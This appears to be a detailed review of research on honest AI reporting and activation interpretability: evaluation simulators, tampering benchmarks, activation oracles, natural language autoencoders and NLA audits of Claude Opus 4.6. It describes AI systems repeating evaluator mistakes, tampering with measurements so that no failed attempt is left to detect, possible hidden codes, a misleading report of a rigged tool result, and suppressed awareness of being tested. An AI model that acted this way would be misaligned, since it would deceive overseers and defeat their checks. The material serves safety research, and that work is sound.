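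An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable given its observations, and *truthful* if it is true. For example, if a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, these properties coincide if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. So if developers could always recognise the truth, they could encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. The theorem addresses cases where developers can't always recognise the truth.

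Economists have methods for getting honest reports from people, such as auctions in which bidders do best by bidding what an item is worth to them, and scoring rules for forecasts. These methods reward honesty in the situation where they are applied. Developers need a model to be honest in situations where nobody scores its answers, so they have to rely on what it learned in training.

### The impossibility theorem

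To model fallible developers, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator E, which might be a person or an automated system. It makes its own best guess at the answer, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches this guess and 0 if it doesn't. The argument then has four premises:

Premise 1: Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.

Premise 2: The evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training distributions.

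Premise 3: The evaluator does make mistakes in some distribution outside training.

Premise 4 is that the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them.

Conclusion: The strategy may produce an *evaluation simulator*, which reports what the evaluator would say, instead of an honest agent.

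The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. By Premise 2, the same answers are best for both goals throughout training. An agent that tries to match the evaluator therefore also gets a perfect result in training on giving the most probable answer, and by Premise 4 it is one of the agents that training might produce. By Premise 3, in some situations this agent will give an answer it considers false.

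Suppose that across all the training reports, the sun shone on exactly the dry days above 15°C, and the evaluator uses this rule to judge whether the sun is shining. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator give identical answers throughout training. The developers then release the system in a hotter country, where strong winds bring clouds even on warm, dry days. Given a report of 25°C, no rain and a strong wind, an honest agent that understands the local winds says that the sun isn't shining. An evaluation simulator may understand the winds equally well, but it says that the sun is shining because the evaluator's rule implies it.

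Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result for imperfect training. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it scores higher by repeating those mistakes, as in the earlier example of 990 against 1,000 labels. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, since the agent can't predict them and may still score highest by giving its own best guess.

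### What the theorem leaves open

The title of the paper is stronger than the theorem. Premise 4 is that training might produce any agent that does well enough, and the other premises establish that the evaluation simulator is one of those agents. The developers therefore have no guarantee of honesty, but they could still succeed. A method that produced honest agents 99% of the time would be consistent with the theorem. Friedl and colleagues call imitation of the evaluator a natural way for an agent to generalise, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

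Real learning algorithms may also be more likely to produce one of two agents that behave identically in training. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. This is right if the whole strategy, including the learning algorithm, selects agents only by their behaviour in training. But gradient descent, for example, might tend to find simpler solutions. Developers who knew that the honest agent was simpler would then no longer be indifferent in the sense of Premise 4. Friedl and colleagues don't analyse such biases.

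Christiano and colleagues consider whether a penalty on complexity might favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to model how a person reasons about the whole scene, while the translator only has to find the relevant concepts in the predictor's state. But if the predictor represents the room as atoms, working out whether a diamond is on the pedestal could take a longer calculation than simulating a person. That calculation could get longer still as predictors become more complex, while the simulator would stay the same size, because its size depends on how complicated people's reasoning is.

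There is some evidence that a learner's own concepts can help. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues in which strong models learned from a weaker model's imperfect labels and avoided some, but not all, of its errors. Harris and colleagues suggest that errors are most likely to persist when they follow a simple pattern, such as agreeing with the user. The errors of an evaluator that trusts the camera also follow a simple pattern.

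Developers could also look inside the model. Christiano and colleagues think developers seem to need information beyond a reporter's behaviour, because many reporters can do equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work but don't offer a solution.

One idea is to penalise a reporter for reading activations from late in the predictor's computation. The predictor should compute that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show afterwards. A direct translator could then answer from the earlier activations, while a human simulator would need the later ones that encode the predicted video.

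Christiano and colleagues respond with the example of a cautious robber who fakes the camera feed first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the fake feed is running, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber hasn't yet decided whether to take it. What people will believe is therefore settled before what actually happens to the diamond, so the penalty would favour a reporter that looks for either fact and stops at the first one it finds.

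Like the reporter, a probe trained on people's labels could pick up the model's prediction of what the evaluator believes instead of what the model itself believes. The internal evidence helps only if it can distinguish the two.

The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption it is hard even to define an honest answer, because the question might be about something with no counterpart in the agent's model of the world.

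### Benchmarks for tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault problem into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each of their examples has a text, several yes/no measurements and a true answer. In the trusted examples, every measurement matches the truth. In some untrusted examples, which the researchers call *fake positives*, every measurement is positive but the true answer is "no". A detection method may use the measurements, but it never sees the true answers for the untrusted examples.

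The trusted examples fit both "the answer is yes" and "all the measurements are positive", just as the vault's training cases fit both reporters. The researchers score a method by how well it ranks real positives above fake ones, measured by AUROC.

In the diamond data, each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list that starts with a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run code that may change the list. Three measurements check whether the vault has a diamond's shine, whether it has a diamond's hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one fake positive, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault always report a diamond's shine and print "Diamond".

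The other data sets are less literal. One contains programs with their test results. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, so it is wrong but still passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

| Data set | True answer to find | Measurements | AUROC for predicting the measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | whether the diamond is still there | three properties of the vault | 0.97 | four methods beat the simple baselines |
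| Generated stories | whether an AI in the story really makes a target profit | three checks by an auditor | 0.92 | the best method was far from perfect |
| Text properties | whether a text meets a condition | three features of an edited version | 0.84 | the best method beat the baselines but was well short of a probe with true labels |
| Function correctness | whether a program is correct | its test results | 0.77 | no method beat the baselines |

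The fourth column gives the results for models that the researchers trained to predict individual measurements. Most of the detection methods start from such a model and train a probe on its activations, hoping that the model had to represent the truth to predict the measurements. Roger and colleagues say that no simple test can confirm this.

The researchers' most successful approach across the data sets was to look for failed tampering. If the hardness check is positive and the shine check is negative, someone may have tried to fool both and fooled only one. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted examples, then used it to look for signs of tampering in examples where every measurement was positive.

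Another probe learned to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives would look stranger than real ones. A third method removed the direction in the activations that encoded whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on the trusted examples. The probe would have to find something else that fitted the labels, ideally the truth. The researchers also tried leaving some untrusted examples out of part of the model's training, so that it would be less likely to learn to connect tampering with a positive overall result.

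The paper is inconsistent about how well these methods worked. For the diamond data, the results section reports that none came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but the summary reports that four did. It is safer to conclude that several methods beat the baselines. On the stories, probes trained on the trusted examples had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to rank the fake positives above the real ones. As with the ally-only probe, the activations contained a useful signal, but the probe learned the wrong direction from the trusted labels.

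Looking for failed tampering works only if failed attempts resemble successful ones. The text and function data contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence behind, which may be why the methods did worse there. The Alignment Research Center had already described a case with no failed attempts at all. In it, an AI begins by installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions exactly match a plan. Any change to the plan then results in no tampering, so people have no botched attempt to learn from.

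The benchmarks also used fixed examples and models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. No system was trying to avoid the detectors. Roger and colleagues asked for tests with more capable models and with agents that have an incentive to evade detection. Three years later, Friedl and colleagues still list such benchmarks among the work they hope to see.

### Describing a stricter evaluator

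In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris and colleagues try to make use of a model's tendency to imitate its evaluator. They add a description of the evaluator, including its weaknesses, to each training prompt. When people use the model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. If the model has learned to give whatever answer the described evaluator would reward, it should then give the answer that an evaluator without those weaknesses would reward.

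In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically biased articles, each labeled with its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then tested the model with the label "unbiased", which it hadn't seen in training. It treated opposing political requests even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original Llama model scored 82.0% with the same "unbiased" instruction, although it refused more requests. The labels therefore prevented some of the damage from biased training, but the model was still less even-handed than the original. The model that graded the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the exact numbers with caution.

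The second experiment used sums such as 4 + 5. A user proposes an answer, and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether it is correct. If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* varies between 0.5 and 1.5. The label gives *s* as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%, and the researchers tested the model at 0%. Labels reduced false agreement from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. The results varied widely, because three of the nine training runs did not overcome the model's tendency to agree.

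This is an easier problem than the vault, where no training example rewards the truth over what the evaluator believes. Here, the model already earned more reward by correcting the user than by agreeing whenever *s* was below 1, which corresponds to labels below about 67%. About half of the training labels therefore rewarded the truth, and the model only had to extend the pattern from 33% down to 0%.

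Harris and colleagues raise another objection themselves. A model might use the label as evidence of which real evaluator is scoring it, and give little weight to a description of an evaluator it has never encountered. They think models will give such descriptions weight to some extent, but are uncertain. The Alignment Research Center had the same worry about asking a predictor what an imaginary sensor would show. A capable predictor might infer that the sensor doesn't exist, so its output could be a guess about why someone typed the description rather than a prediction of what the sensor would have recorded.

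## Models that describe another model's activations in words

Researchers have built language models, called verbalizers, that take in another model's activations and describe them in words. They do a similar job to the imaginary reporter in the vault example. A verbalizer is more flexible than a probe, which only scores the one property that its labels define. But because a verbalizer is a language model, it can also write a fluent, specific description of something that isn't in the activations.

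### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. Karvonen and colleagues gave it this name in 2025, and Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, explain how it works. The oracle and the target model (the one under inspection) are copies of the same language model, each with a small set of extra weights for its own task. To question the oracle, researchers follow these steps:

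1. Run a prompt through the target model and save its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens.
2. Give the oracle a prompt that contains ten placeholder tokens and a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?"
3. At an early layer of the oracle, add one saved activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

If r is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and h is the saved one, step 3 replaces r with

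r + s‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r, and s is a constant that normally equals 1. For example, if r is (3, 4), its length is 5. If h is (0, 20), its direction is (0, 1), so the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). An h of (0, 2) would give the same result, because only the direction of h gets through. An oracle of this kind therefore can't read anything that the target stores in an activation's length, as some small recurrent networks do.

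Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, each pairing saved activations with the desired output. Some examples asked about the instructions the target had received, some asked yes/no classification questions, and others asked for the words around the saved activations. When the right answer is in the text that produced the activations, an oracle that reconstructs the text and answers from it may do as well as one that translates the activations directly.

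### Where a verbalizer's answer comes from

Suppose a verbalizer reads an activation from a sentence about Alice and reports that she comes from Canada. That detail could have come from the target model's own knowledge, represented in the activation, from a mention of Canada in the sentence, or from a guess based on the verbalizer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information "privileged" if someone can get it by inspecting the target model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

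Researchers have tested two close relatives of activation oracles, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes uses a verbalizer (the model that describes the activations) with no special training, and inserts one token's activation at each of the verbalizer's layers in turn. This produces one answer per layer, and the method counts as correct if any answer is right. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations of all the tokens at one layer.

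The first test used a benchmark of simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. As a control, the researchers gave the same language model the original text and the question, without any activations. These are the average scores over six kinds of fact:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

LIT did better than the text-only control on some kinds of fact. With Llama, for example, it named athletes' sports correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the control. But neither method was better on average. Like the no-image control for vision-language models, the text-only control shows that a good score on the benchmark doesn't require the activations, though the verbalizers may still have used them.

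The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. A language model given the reconstructed text but no activations also averaged 64%. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to do well by recovering the target's input and answering from information stored in its own weights.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. The verbalizer had never seen these people. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so that a good guesser could often infer the country. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they used made-up attributes as well. These are the scores for naming the country with Llama:

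| Attributes | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 72% | 17% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the attributes were made up, both methods scored zero on all six. When the verbalizer received activations from a model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the verbalizer misread the activations, because a model can store a fact in its weights without computing it in the activation that researchers save. In a follow-up, the researchers also trained the verbalizer on a made-up world of this kind. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT was right 24% of the time when both models had learned the facts, and 27% when only the verbalizer had. Some of these answers must have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most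 ten possible values. But a verbalizer that read the facts from the target should have done better when the target had learned them. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 25%, so those activations may have contained little information about the facts.

### Finding a word that isn't in the text

Verbalizers have a better chance to show that they can read privileged information in Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word game. Researchers fine-tune a target model to give hints about a word without ever saying it, then ask an oracle for the word. Torrielli and colleagues used 20 words and took the activations from the prompt (for example, "Hint me"), before the target had written any hints. The prompts were the same for every word, so an oracle without the activations could be right at most 5% of the time.

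When the four oracles in this study answered in their own words, they were right between 22% and 43% of the time, so oracles can convey information that isn't in the text. But their accuracy varied about tenfold from word to word and also depended on the layer. For one target model, accuracy was 6% halfway through the model and 41% three quarters of the way through.

An oracle that is usually wrong could still be useful if people could tell which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five measures of confidence, using 6,000 questions for each oracle. The AUROC shows how well each measure ranks right answers above wrong ones.

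| Measure of confidence | Accuracy of the answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Score each of the 20 possible words and take the likeliest | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |
| Sample 20 answers and count how many agree | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of "very high" among five confidence labels | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |

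The confidence score that an oracle writes is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another wrote 100% after both a right answer and a wrong one in an example where the secret word was "blue". Estimating confidence from agreement among samples gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

Scoring the 20 possible words works best because it excludes generic words. When the oracle answered in free text, most of its wrong answers contained none of the 20 words, and it wrote "secret" or "password" instead. On the same questions, scoring the list found the right word between a third and a half of the time.

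However, this method always returns a word from the list, even if the right one isn't on it. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list. In that case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend checking how often samples agree. This needs no labels, although five secret words with known answers are enough to make the agreement rate a better estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

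### Oracles that miss the word they trained on

Agreement among samples can't reveal an error that the oracle makes consistently. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found such errors in the same kind of game. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained separate oracles on activations from the original model and from each fine-tuned copy.

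One would expect an oracle that trained on the "leaf" model's activations to be especially good at finding "leaf". It was especially bad at it. These are the results for target models that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the game:

| The oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 94% | 99% |
| a model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
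| a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The problem depends on the oracle's training word. When a target model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

The oracle seems to have encoded the word without using it to answer. A linear probe on one of its late layers identified the word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. However, each word had its own fine-tuned models, so the probe may partly have recognised the model instead of the word. When the researchers removed the effects of oracle training from layers 18 to 23, the oracle gave the right word a higher probability again.

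A plausible cause of the failure is that the oracle learned to ignore traces of the word, because they were present in all the training activations but never helped to answer a training question. Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact computation responsible. These oracles often gave the wrong word with high confidence, so a confidence score wouldn't have revealed the error.

The study covers one fairly small model and five words. With target models that refused to give hints, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Still, anyone who trains an oracle on the model they want to audit should compare it with one trained on a different version of that model.

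### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles also depend on someone asking the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is text.

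An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* receives one activation h, in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only that description and computes an activation ĥ, which should be as close as possible to h. Training has two phases:

1. Warm start. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as if it were a word. The researchers therefore ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read pieces of text and guess which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
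2. Reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. Descriptions that lead to a smaller error ‖h − ĥ‖² earn a higher reward, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write similar ones. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its warm start.

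The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If h̄ is the average activation, then

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

For example, suppose the average squared distance between the activations and their mean, h̄, is 0.5, and the average squared distance between the activations and their reconstructions is 0.15. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always output h̄, whatever the description, would have an FVE of 0.

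The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model, it took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

### Why a false description can earn full marks

This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Suppose half of the texts are about dogs and half are about cooking, and the activation is 1 for dogs and −1 for cooking. Suppose also that the verbalizer writes "This text is about cooking" for every text about dogs, and "This text is about dogs" for every text about cooking. The reconstructor can learn to map "cooking" to 1 and "dogs" to −1. It then rebuilds every activation perfectly, so the FVE is 1 even though every description is false.

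The warm start makes such a complete reversal unlikely. But the warm start used summaries of the text written by another model, which had no access to the activations, and the loss doesn't reward the verbalizer for keeping the claims in those summaries true.

A related risk is that the verbalizer's wording could carry a code that only the reconstructor can read. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without a warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. They tested for hidden codes by rewriting finished descriptions and checking how well the reconstructor still worked. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Summarising them in two or three sentences lowered it a lot, but that could be because a summary leaves out information.

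This is good evidence that the reconstructor doesn't depend on exact words or their order. But it doesn't rule out the code in the dogs-and-cooking example. A French translation of "This text is about cooking" has the same false meaning, so the reconstructor could decode it as well as the original.

### Which claims tend to be true

To see how often the descriptions are wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and compared them with the text. For one text, about Korean historical records, a claim about the theme might be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, while a more specific claim might name a king or quote a sentence.

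Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of Korean royal records, although the text didn't refer to it. Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

Deleting a claim from the description and measuring how much the reconstructor's error rises is only a weak check on that claim. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were noisy. Deleting a false claim that was related to the text also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated false one. We should expect this, because the name of the wrong Korean book still helps the reconstructor find the right subject.

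*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for openly available models. A language model compared the NLAs' claims with the source text, leaving out predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation. Between 76% and 93% of the remaining claims were unsupported or contradicted by that text.

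The same descriptions were still informative. A model that read only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In a harder test, a model had to use only the description to answer a two-option question, such as who lent a book to whom. Without a description, it gave the right answer a probability of 50%. With descriptions from the researchers' own fully trained NLAs, the geometric average of this probability rose to between about 68% and 82%.

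One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the model's activations gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but two of the surnames end much like the real one. A reconstructor could use that resemblance to recover the activations, but a person reading the description would get the wrong name.

### Starting from false descriptions

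Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested how much an NLA's claims depend on its warm start. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code. One had a normal warm start. For the other's warm start, they told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but false. For example, when the text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

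Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the NLAs' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text:

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended with almost the same FVE as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made this NLA slightly more truthful but made the normal one less truthful.

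The training did remove some kinds of false statement. In another version, the researchers ended each of Claude's summaries with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer stopped writing this sentence within the first 100 of roughly 780 training steps. A false statement can help the reconstructor tell activations apart if it varies with the text, but this one was the same for every activation and used up some of the limited space.

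The researchers propose two explanations for the high FVE. One is that a few true fragments may carry most of the information. Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode, as in the dogs-and-cooking example.

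Both explanations could be partly right. Researchers could compare them by swapping the false claims between descriptions while leaving the quoted endings in place. If the FVE hardly changed, the endings would account for most of it.

The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own run, which had reached an FVE of 0.75. Larger NLAs seem to do better. The researchers put the share of plausible claims for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA at 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. But using less data probably doesn't fully explain the low rate for Qwen, because when Lek and colleagues tested Anthropic's own NLA for the same model, only about 7% of its claims had support in the text.

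The Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than either Qwen NLA. So FVE doesn't rank NLAs for different models by how true their claims are.

### Changing what the training rewards

The studies differ on whether confabulation gets worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its rate stayed roughly constant for Claude models. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three smaller open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages both became more common as the FVE rose. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The two studies used models of different sizes, different warm-start summaries and different judges, any of which could explain the difference in results.

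Lek and colleagues also show that the usual loss can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four points: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The reconstructor must output a point at distance 1 from the centre. Without a description, it might output (1, 0), which gives squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 for the four possibilities, an average of 2.

Now suppose the description is "horizontal" and is correct, so only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) remain. If the reconstructor outputs (1, 0), the squared error is 0 or 4, and the average is still 2. No other output gives a lower average. The description rules out half of the possibilities but doesn't reduce the expected error, because the average of the remaining activations hasn't changed. In general, if μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the smallest possible expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖.

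An alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after correcting for scale, is near (0.55, 0.5). This is almost as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0), so the noisy copy alone is weak evidence for either. The word "horizontal" now helps a lot because it rules out (0, 1). The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes noise at many noise levels.

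| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual method | The same, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy from the description, usual method | The same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative on this measure and contained fewer false claims, but the text still did not support most of their claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can also favour unsupported wording. The swapped descriptions of dogs and cooking would receive as high a reward as true ones, since the reconstructor could still use them to rule out half of the activations. The researchers also relied on automated judges and caution that other differences between the training runs may explain some of the improvement.

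### What a high FVE is evidence for

The only information the reconstructor receives about a particular activation is its description, so by the data-processing inequality, a high FVE on new activations means that the descriptions carry information about them. This rules out a verbalizer that writes the same plausible sentences about every activation.

But the FVE measures the information that the reconstructor can use, and the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer. A person who reads the words in their ordinary sense can draw different information from them, so a description that lets the reconstructor recover much of the activation can still mislead the person.

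A high FVE also doesn't guarantee that the description mentions the fact an auditor cares about. If that fact accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, a description can leave it out and still reach an FVE of 0.99.

The rates of false claims also have a limitation, because the judge checks descriptions against the text and not against the activation. If a model misrepresents "The man with the children" as having a plural subject, an accurate description of the activation would include that error, and the judge would count it as a false claim. Some apparent confabulations may therefore be accurate readings of false representations, though it is hard to explain three different names for one singer this way.

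To check whether a description reports something the model uses, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Claude Opus 4.6 continued a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Before it began that line, the NLA's description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and also changed related words such as "carrot". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation.

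This worked about half the time, and the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit might simply have made those words more likely, since both appeared in the edited description. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, the model's rhyme didn't change. The description also included a quote about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the prompt. The successful edits therefore support the description's claim about the rabbit but not its other claims.

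## Checking a reading when the model's belief cannot be observed

If a description of an activation mentions a book that isn't in the text, anyone who has the text can catch the error. But we have nothing to compare with a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. Asking the model isn't a reliable check, because the question may prompt the suspicion, and a deceptive model could deny it.

We can still test such a reading by checking its predictions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they used an NLA to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They compared the NLA's descriptions with another method, looked for evidence outside the model, and changed the inputs in ways that should have made the model more or less suspicious.

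### An answer that didn't come from the tool

In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. Its answer was correct but misleading about what the tool had returned.

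The model might have worked out 491 before it called the tool, or it might have redone the calculation after seeing a strange result. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer beforehand and then returned to it. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone.

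They checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature inside a network contributes to a particular answer. Features are recurring patterns in the activations that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. The final answer drew on both the stored result and the tool's 492, but more strongly on the stored result.

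Readers can guess from the transcript that 491 didn't come from the tool, so agreement on that point is weak evidence that the reading is correct. The timing is more useful because it can't be determined from the transcript. A more direct test would replace the stored answer with one from another problem and check whether the reported number changes.

The model relied on its own earlier result rather than the tool's new output. This gave the right number because the tool was wrong. If the earlier result had been wrong and the tool right, doing the same thing would have produced an error.

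### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. One user who got a reply in Russian had mentioned vodka. The word does not seem to have been the cue, since the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

They then counted how often the descriptions named each language in five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions named the language of the reply well before the model began to write it and hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the NLA's mentions of languages were not simply random.

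According to the descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples had paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. They later found training data of this kind.

I think finding the faulty training data is better evidence than agreement with a second interpretability method, because the training files exist independently of the NLA and can't share its errors. The hypothesis was also specific enough that the search could easily have failed. However, the faulty data would explain the replies equally well if the activations represented "the reply will be in Russian" instead of "the user is Russian", so finding it doesn't confirm the exact wording of the descriptions.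 We also don't know how many other hypotheses from the NLA were not confirmed, and published case studies tend to be the successful ones.

### Does the model suspect a test?

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, so developers want to detect that suspicion. They usually look for it in the model's written reasoning, but this can miss a lot. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and the later Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the newer model raised the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

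In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, it decided against blackmail and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the following procedure:

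1. Pick 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out its tool calls.
2. Get an NLA description of the activation at each token.
3. Have a language model grade whether each description refers to a test or benchmark, and not just to the format or subject of the task.
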